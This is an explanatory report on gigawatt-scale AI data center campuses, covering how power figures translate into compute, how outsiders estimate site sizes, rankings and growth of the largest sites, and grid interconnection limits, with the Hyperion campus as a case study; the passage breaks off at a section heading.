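# Gigawatt-scale AI campuses: how electricity, cooling and construction time limit the compute at one site

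## What is a gigawatt-scale AI campus, and how does electrical power become compute?

A gigawatt-scale AI campus is a group of data center buildings that can draw about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, of electricity to run the chips that train and operate AI models. The first campuses reached that size in 2026. Each holds hundreds of thousands of chips and costs tens of billions of dollars. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 1 GW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

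AI campuses are built to provide compute, the capacity to perform the calculations that train and run AI models. The electricity supply largely determines how much compute a site can host, so the industry usually describes campuses in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts, though those figures can mean several different things.

### What counts as one site

A site, or campus, is one or more data center buildings on adjoining land that share a power supply and a local network and operate as one facility. Epoch AI's database uses a slightly looser definition, grouping buildings that share a chip owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

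A named project can include more than one site. Project Rainier, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, spans three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). In October 2025, Anthropic's models were running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Only about half of them, 500,000, were at the project's main campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

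Companies want compute in one place mainly for training, in which thousands of chips work on the same model at once. Each chip handles a share of the data or a part of the model, and the chips must exchange results before they can take the next step. A chip waiting for data draws power without doing useful work, so builders keep the links short and fast. According to an account carried by the news site OODA Loop, hundreds of thousands of miles of optical fiber join the chips at New Carlisle into one machine. Links between distant sites are harder to keep fast and add points of failure.

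Location matters much less for answering users' questions. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Builders can therefore choose sites where electricity is available. Not every campus works as one machine all the time. For example, Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI campus in Memphis, Tennessee, serves three companies.

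### From the power plant to the chip, and out again as heat

A campus takes electricity from the grid, from generators on or near its land, or from both. Grid power arrives over transmission lines, often at hundreds of thousands of volts. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so less energy is lost as heat in the wires. At the edge of the campus, a substation, which is a yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage and divides the supply among the buildings. Smaller transformers lower the voltage again. Inside the halls, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip reduce the voltage to around one volt, with a little energy lost at every step from the substation to the chip.

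Batteries can supply power for the first moments of an outage, until backup generators, usually diesel, take over. Plans for one Project Rainier data center include 238 backup generators.

The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) and takes up about half a square meter of floor space. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI compares this to the power used by 100 American homes.

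Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. In most new AI data centers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, absorbs heat and passes it to a loop of water. The water carries the heat out of the hall to equipment that releases it into the outside air, either directly or by evaporating water. New Carlisle is an exception, since Amazon cools it with outside air and has no large cooling units around the buildings.

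The chips get less than half of the electricity (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). According to the ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for every watt that a GPU draws, the other parts of its server, such as memory and ordinary processors, draw about half a watt. Network switches and management computers bring the total to about 1.74 watts. If cooling, conversion losses and lighting add another 40%, the site needs 2.44 watts for each watt at the chip, so the chips receive about 41% of the supply.

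### Which gigawatt?

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Facility power is IT power plus whatever cooling, conversion losses and other equipment draw. The ratio of the two is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

Operators usually publish PUE as an annual average, and Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Engineers have to size a site's electrical connection for the worst conditions, such as a hot afternoon when the chillers work hardest, so they need the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

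Companies differ in whether they announce IT power or facility power. The developer of a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, gives its size as 1.4 GW, meaning IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts that to about 2 GW of facility power, given the hot summers and a cooling system that uses extra electricity to save water.

New Carlisle is an example of how easily this can mislead. The IT figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column shows those figures multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2.

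| New Carlisle | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 626 | about 750 |
| March 2026 | 910 | about 1,090 |
| October 2026 | 1,037 | about 1,240 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 1,925 | about 2,310 |

In the spring of 2026, a report that New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt and an estimate of 910 MW could both be right, because the first referred to demand at the meter and the second to the demand of the computers alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast that the site would cross 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, about two months earlier than later estimates indicated. A newsletter, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, described Epoch AI's timeline as one of "deployed IT power", but New Carlisle did not reach 1 GW of IT power until about October.

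The table also mixes operational capacity, which a site can draw now, with projected capacity, which construction already under way should deliver. A third figure, announced capacity, is what the owner says the site may reach, and it can far exceed what is being built. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a plan by the Japanese investor SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy for 10 GW of data centers in southern Ohio, about eight times the facility power of New Carlisle in October.

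A reported power figure can leave unclear which buildings it covers and whether it includes cooling and electrical losses. In December 2025 Musk wrote that a third building would bring the Memphis complex to almost 2 GW, which SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI’s ‘Colossus’ data center* (2025) reported as "total computing capacity". The figure could cover both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 in early 2027, and adding the 340 MW of the older Colossus 1 gives 1,871 MW. The figure could also be the total power for Colossus 2 alone, which would need almost 2 GW if cooling and losses added a typical 30% to its IT power.

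Megawatts are also easy to confuse with megawatt-hours. A megawatt is a rate, like a car's speed, and a megawatt-hour is an amount of energy, like the distance the car covers. A site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Real sites use less because hardware sits idle or needs maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would be about 5.3 to 7 million megawatt-hours. Comparisons with cities often mix capacity with average draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares the capacity of campuses with San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW, although a city's peak is well above its average.

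### From megawatts to compute

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of a site's compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the compute of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies used to train models in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip to H100-equivalents, divide the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) it can perform per second by the H100's peak, 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

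Colossus 2 makes a good worked example because its owner disclosed the hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on the S-1, the document that SpaceX, the site's owner, filed for its stock market listing. It lists a first cluster of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 of the newer GB300, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Together that makes 440,000 processors, whose servers draw about 830 MW. The rest is arithmetic:

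- Network switches and other shared computing equipment add 14%, so IT power is 830 × 1.14 = 946 MW.
- Each processor can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site's peak is 440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.2 × 10²¹.
- Dividing by the speed of one H100 gives 2.2 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 1.112 million H100-equivalents.
- Per megawatt of IT power, that is 1,112,000 ÷ 946, or about 1,175.

"Processor" here means a single GPU. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that contains two GPUs, which would double the compute, but the power figures rule out that reading. The first cluster's 210 MW, shared among 110,000 processors, comes to 1.9 kilowatts each, or about 137 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs. That fits a rack whose GPUs alone use more than 100 kilowatts. If each processor were a pair of GPUs, a rack would draw only half as much, which is less than its GPUs use.

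The 946 MW figure dates from the summer of 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is almost unchanged, at 1,184 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

The amount of compute per megawatt depends on the chips. Colossus 1 opened in August 2024 with an estimated 25,000 H100-equivalents on 35 MW, or about 710 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. Shackelford County, due in late 2028, should host 4.2 million on 1.4 GW of IT power, or 3,000 per megawatt, if the current trend in chip efficiency continues. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that IT power at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, will rise by two thirds between 2026 and 2028 while compute grows four and a half times. Less advanced chips provide less compute from the same power supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates about 480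 H100-equivalents per megawatt at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The records for single sites are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, record compute has doubled every seven months and record power every ten. Compute has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so compute per unit of power has risen by about 40% a year.

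A cap on a site's power therefore caps its compute only for a given generation of chips. If compute per watt improves by 40% a year, an owner who could never get more power could still nearly double the site's compute in two years by replacing every chip, though this would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of the price of the whole campus, and newer racks may also need new cooling and wiring. H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of some chips, because the unit excludes memory and network speed, and real training runs reach only a fraction of peak performance.

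### How outsiders estimate a site

Owners rarely publish as much as SpaceX did, so most public figures for individual sites are estimates. Epoch AI's start with satellite images. Three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Since the heat that leaves a building must roughly match the electricity that enters it, the cooling units also reveal the site's size. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then make a deduction for heat that does not come from the computers:

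IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. At Colossus 2, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in September. Both estimated the cooling capacity at around 200 MW.

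Backup generators pollute the air, so local authorities usually require a permit that states their number and size. The generators' total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest new campuses increasingly install too little backup to run the whole site. A chip count, where one exists, gives a more reliable estimate of a site's power than its cooling equipment does. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

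The method can produce large errors when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was plainly too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes such judgments hard for others to repeat. SemiAnalysis sells its own model and does not publish it.

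Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, which makes this a lenient test. Estimates of when buildings start running can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI halved its figure for the capacity in operation at Abilene, from 0.6 to 0.3 GW, after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that fewer buildings were running than the images had suggested.

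New Carlisle's power is even harder to estimate because the site has no outdoor cooling units to count. Epoch AI inferred the latest increase, from 910 to 1,037 MW, based on the usual delay between finishing a building's roof and starting operations there. An error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the site's IT power between about 740 and 1,450 MW.

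## How large are the biggest sites today, and how fast are they growing?

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI campus by IT power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle had 1,037 MW, and every other site was below a gigawatt. Stargate Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, but it also counts as a gigawatt campus by facility power, because it would draw about 1,150 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. Campuses this large are still unusual, as the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, an average of about 160 MW each.

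The table lists the five largest sites and four others that are unfinished or not yet open. "Owner" means the owner of the chips, who may rent the buildings. Projected sizes assume that builders finish on schedule.

| Site | Owner (users) | Main power source | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection) | On-site gas | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW, early 2027 |
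| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic) | Grid | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 MW, early 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (OpenAI) | Grid, some on-site gas | 824 | 1,019,000 | No further growth listed |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Grid and on-site gas | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 MW, mid-2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft (Microsoft, probably OpenAI) | Grid | 636 | 769,000 | No further growth listed |
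| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft (probably Microsoft and OpenAI) | Grid | 369 | 446,000 | 2,263 MW, spring 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Grid | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW, early 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle (OpenAI) | On-site generation | 0 | 0 | 1,750 MW, end of 2028 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (OpenAI) | Gas, solar and nuclear (planned) | First 200 due December 2026 | First 250,000 due December 2026 | 1,000 MW, early 2028 |

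### The order depends on the measure

On November 6, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power, ahead of Colossus 2, which had 946 MW. Colossus 2 already led in compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000. An update later that month added 300 MW to Colossus 2, which put it first on both measures. New Carlisle is now second by power but third by compute, because Abilene has about 200,000 more H100-equivalents with four fifths as much power.

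The reason is that New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Nvidia chips at the other operating sites in the table provide between 1,140 and 1,240. For the same reason, Fairwater Atlanta took the compute record from New Carlisle when it opened in October 2025, even though it had less power (321 MW, compared with 398 MW at New Carlisle).

The ranking is also uncertain. Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by only 20%, and estimates of IT power can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta have effectively the same compute.

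Such an estimate can change considerably, as it did for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. The site consists of weatherproof tents, conventional data centers and halls leased from other companies, spread along the length of a business park. In early September, Epoch AI's timeline projected that it would reach 785 MW by the end of October. But an infrared drone video from August 31 showed warm roof vents on only four of the six tents beside one of the on-site gas plants, and turbines running at about 69% of the plant's 200 MW. Based on this video, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* later put the site at 471 MW in August and projected 676 MW for November 30, assuming that two gas plants would be fully running by then. The 676 MW in the table is therefore partly a forecast based on the plants' published schedules.

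A site's size also depends on which buildings are counted as part of it. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, but Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites' energy supply, treats them as one project. Together they have 1,586 MW of IT power. At Abilene, Microsoft plans to have 672 MW running by late 2027 in an expansion that Epoch AI counts as a separate data center. Adding that to the Stargate buildings would give a campus of about 1.5 GW. A stricter definition might instead split Prometheus, whose buildings are scattered, into several sites.

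### Several companies may share a site

The owner of the largest site may not have the most compute for its own models. SpaceXAI, formed when Musk's AI company xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026 (The Decoder, *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*), now rents out much of what it built. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and began using Colossus 2 in June.

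The AI company Reflection followed in July. It is paying $150 million a month for GB300 chips at Colossus 2, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. At that rate, the $6.3 billion deal would last three and a half years.

Anthropic has access to about 1.09 million H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and Colossus 1 combined, though it owns neither site. That is more than Abilene's total. The figure excludes Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, for which there is no public breakdown by user.

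The developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models there, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The site is part of a network of Fairwater campuses, which Microsoft told SiliconANGLE (2025) it had spread across several regions to get enough power. The Wisconsin campus is about 700 miles from the Atlanta site.

### From 237 MW to more than a gigawatt

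In August 2024, Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record for IT power at one site, with 237 MW. The record has since grown more than fivefold. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the six records between August 2024 and June 2026, and the last column below gives the trend's value on each date.

| Date | Record-holder | IT power (MW) | Trend (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | 210 |
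| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 320 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 430 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 650 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 790 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 960 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,280 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,380 |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 1,710 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 3,440 |
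| March 2028 (projected) | New Carlisle | 1,925 | 4,090 |
| May 2028 (projected) | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 4,650 |

The trend's doubling time is ten months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Six points can't support a much narrower interval, particularly when two of them are New Carlisle beating its own record. The records set since June are somewhat below the trend line. From Papillion to Colossus 2 in November, the doubling time was closer to 12 months.

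Compute has grown faster, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis has a central estimate of 3.3 times a year. When Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates to allow for errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. In that analysis, Prometheus held the record in February and again in May 2026, but in the October estimates it never did. The overall trend is still similar after this correction. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1.475 million in late November 2026, an increase of 3.4 times a year.

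Both rates are higher than earlier ones. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025, quoted by Human Progress, found that each year computing performance grew 2.5-fold and power requirements doubled.

Better chips account for the gap between the two trends, but the gain in compute per megawatt between any two sites can differ considerably from the overall 40% a year. Papillion had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt when it set its record in August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has 1,184, an improvement of about 70% a year. But Colossus 1, which opened that same month in 2024, already had about 710, and the improvement from there to Colossus 2 is only about 25% a year.

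### The projected leaders to 2028

Colossus 2 should set the next power record in early 2027, when a third building brings it to 1,531 MW. The projections show no further record until Hyperion opens in Louisiana in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists 1,632 MW of IT power for the site, or just under 2 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. This agrees with the initial capacity of 2 GW in Jain's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Jain also lists a possible expansion to 5 GW, but that capacity is only announced.

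New Carlisle would regain the record in March 2028, and Fairwater Wisconsin would pass it two months later with 2,263 MW. Stargate New Mexico is due to reach 1,750 MW at the end of that year, when Fairwater Wisconsin would already be larger.

Ranking the sites by compute would again give a different order. Fairwater Wisconsin would have 39% more power than Hyperion but only 9% more compute (4.5 million H100-equivalents versus 4.1 million). New Carlisle would have more power than Hyperion but less than half its compute, even with newer Trainium3 chips in its future buildings. These compute figures are less reliable than the power figures because they also depend on which chips the owners can buy in 2027 and 2028.

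Stargate UAE would still be smaller than the largest American sites. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, owns the site, and OpenAI plans to use it. In Epoch AI's timeline, the first 200 MW starts in December 2026 and the site reaches its full 1,000 MW in January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. It would then be roughly as large as New Carlisle is now, and more than twice the size of the DayOne campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia. DayOne had 473 MW in Epoch AI's November data, which made it the fifth largest in the world at the time. Adding 800 MW in 13 months is fast, though New Carlisle added about 640 MW in the 16 months to October 2026. Coverage is thinner outside the United States, so the ranking could be missing a large foreign site.

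### Did Fairwater Wisconsin shrink?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, when a fourth building would open, but called this estimate more speculative than its others. The current projection of 2,263 MW looks like a cut of almost a third.

Part of that cut comes from a change of measure. The 3.3 GW was facility power, and the 2,263 MW is IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the new figure becomes:

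2,263 MW × 1.2 = 2,716 MW, or about 2.7 GW of facility power

On the same measure, the projected final size fell by about 18%. The schedule changed much more. The current timeline has only two buildings running at the end of 2027, with 737 MW of IT power, or about 880 MW of facility power. That is roughly a quarter of the earlier projection for that date.

The buildings also need less power than the 2025 projection of around a gigawatt each. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the first has 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW with cooling and losses. Microsoft then changed its plans for the rest of the campus. Satellite images from May 2026 show workers preparing the ground for nine more buildings, which would average about 170 MW of IT power each.

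The new projection also has weaknesses. It assumes that each of the nine buildings will take two years from May 2026, so the timeline adds all nine on a single day in May 2028. Microsoft will probably open them in stages. The regional grid operator, MISO, was also planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, more than three times what the first building needs. Microsoft may have reserved power well ahead of construction, or the estimates for the first two buildings may be too low.

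### Is growth slowing?

The three record-holders projected for 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI let the growth rate change partway through, the best fit had growth slowing from 2.3 to 1.5 times a year between the past records and the projected ones. At the lower rate, power would double about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it rests on five projected points. In simulations that allowed for errors in the past estimates, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and at the low end the 2028 sites would be on trend.

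The way the database selects sites may also make growth appear to slow. It includes a planned campus only once construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to an operating site in under two years. A site that starts construction in early 2027 could therefore open before the end of 2028 without appearing in any current projection. Owners can also expand existing sites sooner than outsiders expect. According to the June 2026 projections, no site would exceed 1.1 million H100-equivalents until October 2027, but Colossus 2 had passed that by a third within six months.

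Delays have the opposite effect, as Fairwater Wisconsin shows. Forecasts for sites close to completion have been more accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its estimate a year later was 1.475 million. By then the first cluster at Colossus 2 was running, while Microsoft had not opened any of the Wisconsin campus and later redesigned most of it.

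## How much power can a grid deliver to one site, and how soon?

The largest campuses planned for 2028 would each draw about 2 GW or more, including cooling and electrical losses. A strong point on the high-voltage grid can deliver that much, but building the connection usually takes years. The region also needs enough power plants to cover the site's demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year. In some regions, spare generating capacity is now scarcer than spare transmission capacity.

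### From request to first power

Interconnection is the process of joining a site to the transmission grid, including the studies, contracts and equipment. The local utility or the owner of the nearby transmission lines does much of the work. PJM (2025), the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, argued that any national interconnection process would have to keep these companies involved because they own and know the critical equipment.

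A developer starts by sending a utility a request that gives the location, the maximum demand in megawatts and the dates by which demand will rise. Many requests are speculative. A developer looking for the fastest connection may apply to several utilities for the same campus and build at only one site, so utilities increasingly ask for proof that the applicant controls the land.

Engineers then carry out a load study. They add the campus to a computer model of the grid at its summer and winter peaks, then remove each line, transformer and generator in turn. If losing any one of them would overload other equipment or push voltages out of range, the grid needs an upgrade. Other simulations test whether the circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit and how the grid would behave in the seconds after a fault.

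The grid upgrades for a gigawatt campus can include a substation, several large transformers and many miles of new line. Customers in the same area often need the same upgrades, so if one withdraws, the utility may have to repeat the study for the rest.

The utility usually wants a deposit and a signed contract before it orders equipment. The contract settles who pays if the campus opens late or uses less power than planned. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests in its territory then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative.

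Construction follows. The utility tests the finished substation and energizes it, often in stages as the buildings open.

### How long the wait is

No regulator publishes nationwide figures on how long large loads typically wait for power. The figures below come from utilities, grid operators and press reports, and they cover different parts of the process.

| Place | Time | What the figure covers | Date of figure |
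|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Request to first power, for sites above 100 MW | 2024 |
| Santa Clara, California | Until 2028 | Completion of a grid upgrade, while two finished data centers stood empty | Late 2025 |
| Northern Louisiana | 3–4 years | Building the first power plants and lines for Meta's Hyperion | August 2025 |
| Central states (Southwest Power Pool) | 90 days | The study alone, on a fast track for large loads | January 2026 |
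| PJM's territory | 1 year | The study alone, under proposed rules | November 2026 |

The short times in the last two rows do not include construction. PJM's figure comes from a plan to study new loads and new generators in a single review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) described the plan the day after PJM filed it. In Texas, the wait depends heavily on location. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect more than 200 GW of large loads by the end of 2025, over twice the highest demand its grid has ever served.

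Equipment alone can take more than two years to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. In late 2023, the firm put the lead time for high-voltage circuit breakers at almost three years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a single unit can weigh hundreds of tons. An owner can save time by ordering before the study ends, but the equipment may not fit the final design.

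New transmission lines can take even longer, because the utility needs permits and the right to cross many people's land. A site beside an existing high-voltage line with spare capacity is therefore much more valuable than similar land elsewhere.

### What one connection can carry

Large transmission lines carry alternating current on three sets of wires. The power they deliver is:

power = √3 × voltage × current

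The √3 appears because engineers state a line's voltage as the difference between two of the three sets. For a 500-kilovolt (kV) line carrying 3,000 amperes:

1.732 × 500,000 V × 3,000 A = 2.6 billion watts, or 2.6 GW

Heat limits how much power a transmission line can carry. Current warms the wires, which expand and sag toward the ground, so a line can carry less on a hot, still day. At the same current, a 230 kV line would carry 1.2 GW, a 345 kV line 1.8 GW and a 765 kV line 4.0 GW. A gigawatt campus therefore needs either a connection at a higher voltage or many lines at a lower one.

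A long line reaches a different limit before it overheats. Alternating current rises and falls 60 times a second, and power flows along a line only if the wave at the receiving end lags slightly behind the wave at the sending end. The relation is:

power = (voltage² ÷ reactance) × sin(lag)

Reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current, and it grows with length. The lag between the voltages at the line's two ends is measured as an angle, with 360 degrees equal to one full cycle. Power peaks at a lag of 90 degrees, beyond which the two ends fall out of step and the connection fails. Operators keep the lag far below 90 degrees so that the grid can recover from a sudden fault.

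Suppose that a 500 kV line has a typical reactance of 0.33 ohms per kilometer and that planners allow a lag of 30 degrees. Over 80 km, the stability limit is about 4.7 GW, so the thermal limit of 2.6 GW is still the tighter constraint. Over 320 km, the stability limit falls to about 1.2 GW, less than half of what the wires could carry without overheating. Voltage also drops along a heavily loaded line, which can reduce the limit further. Engineers can recover some of the lost capacity with capacitors that cancel part of the reactance.

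The N-1 rule lowers the usable figure again. It requires a grid to keep running after losing any single line, transformer or generator. Suppose two 500 kV lines supply a campus and each can carry 2.6 GW. The campus can count on only 2.6 GW, because if one line fails, the other must immediately carry the whole load. A third line would raise the dependable supply to 5.2 GW. Likewise, a 1.8 GW campus with 600 MW transformers needs three to carry its load and a fourth in case one fails.

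Physics therefore sets no fixed ceiling on the power that a grid can bring to one place. Three short 500 kV lines could supply a 5 GW campus, provided that the network behind them could too. The obstacles are the cost, the land and the years it takes to build the lines. (The opposite failure, in which the campus itself suddenly disconnects, creates a separate problem for the grid.)

### Lines are no use without spare plants

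Even a campus with excellent transmission lines can't run at full power if the region is short of generation. The region needs enough generation to meet peak demand, which usually comes on a summer afternoon or winter morning, when people use the most air conditioning or heating. Planners call this resource adequacy. PJM (2026) measures it by how often, on average, available capacity would fall short of demand. PJM also adjusts each plant's capacity for how much it can contribute when supplies are tight, so a solar farm counts for far less than its maximum output.

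By this test PJM is already short. Its December 2025 auction for capacity in the year starting June 2027 fell about 6.6 GW short of its reliability target, which is as much as six or seven one-gigawatt campuses would use. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. The growth can be concentrated in one utility's area. According to the same order, AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

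New plants have to wait for connections too. MISO, the grid operator whose territory runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, has about 125 GW of proposed generation and storage in its study cycles, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*. Developers abandon many such projects, and storage can't replace a plant that must run for days. Gas plants can run that long, but their turbines are slow to obtain.

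### Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, has to add both power lines and power plants to supply Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta announced the project in December 2024, when Entergy was already expecting a power shortage. According to a statement by Entergy (2026), a plan it had presented to regulators in May 2023 projected deficits from 2027, before counting any demand from Meta.

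On August 20, 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted four to one to approve three gas plants of 754 MW each, 2,262 MW in total. It also approved a 500 kV line, a substation and other upgrades. The plants would cost $3.2 billion and the whole package about $5 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy did not invite competing bids for the plants. Its vice president Larry Hand told the commission that the company had to move fast to meet Meta's schedule.

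These plants belong to Entergy and supply its grid as well as Meta. Two of them, at the Franklin Farms Power Station, are next to the campus and will together provide about 1,500 MW. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities* describes them as supporting customers statewide. The third will be north of Baton Rouge, so its power has to reach Hyperion over transmission lines.

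Public figures for the first phase's demand range from 1.8 to 2.2 GW. MISO's plans show a grid load of 1.8 GW, Epoch AI projects just under 2 GW of facility power, and Meta told regulators it might require 2.2 GW. Epoch expected the new substations to enter service in December 2026, more than a year before the campus opens.

The N-1 rule explains why Hyperion needs the grid even with so much generation nearby. If one of the three plants failed, the other two would produce 1,508 MW, and the rest of Entergy's system would have to supply the other 300 MW or so of a 1.8 GW load. Epoch AI assumes that the turbines will mainly serve as backup, but Hand told commissioners that Entergy had planned the new generation around Meta's 2.2 GW, which implies that they will run regularly.

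**The request for seven more plants**

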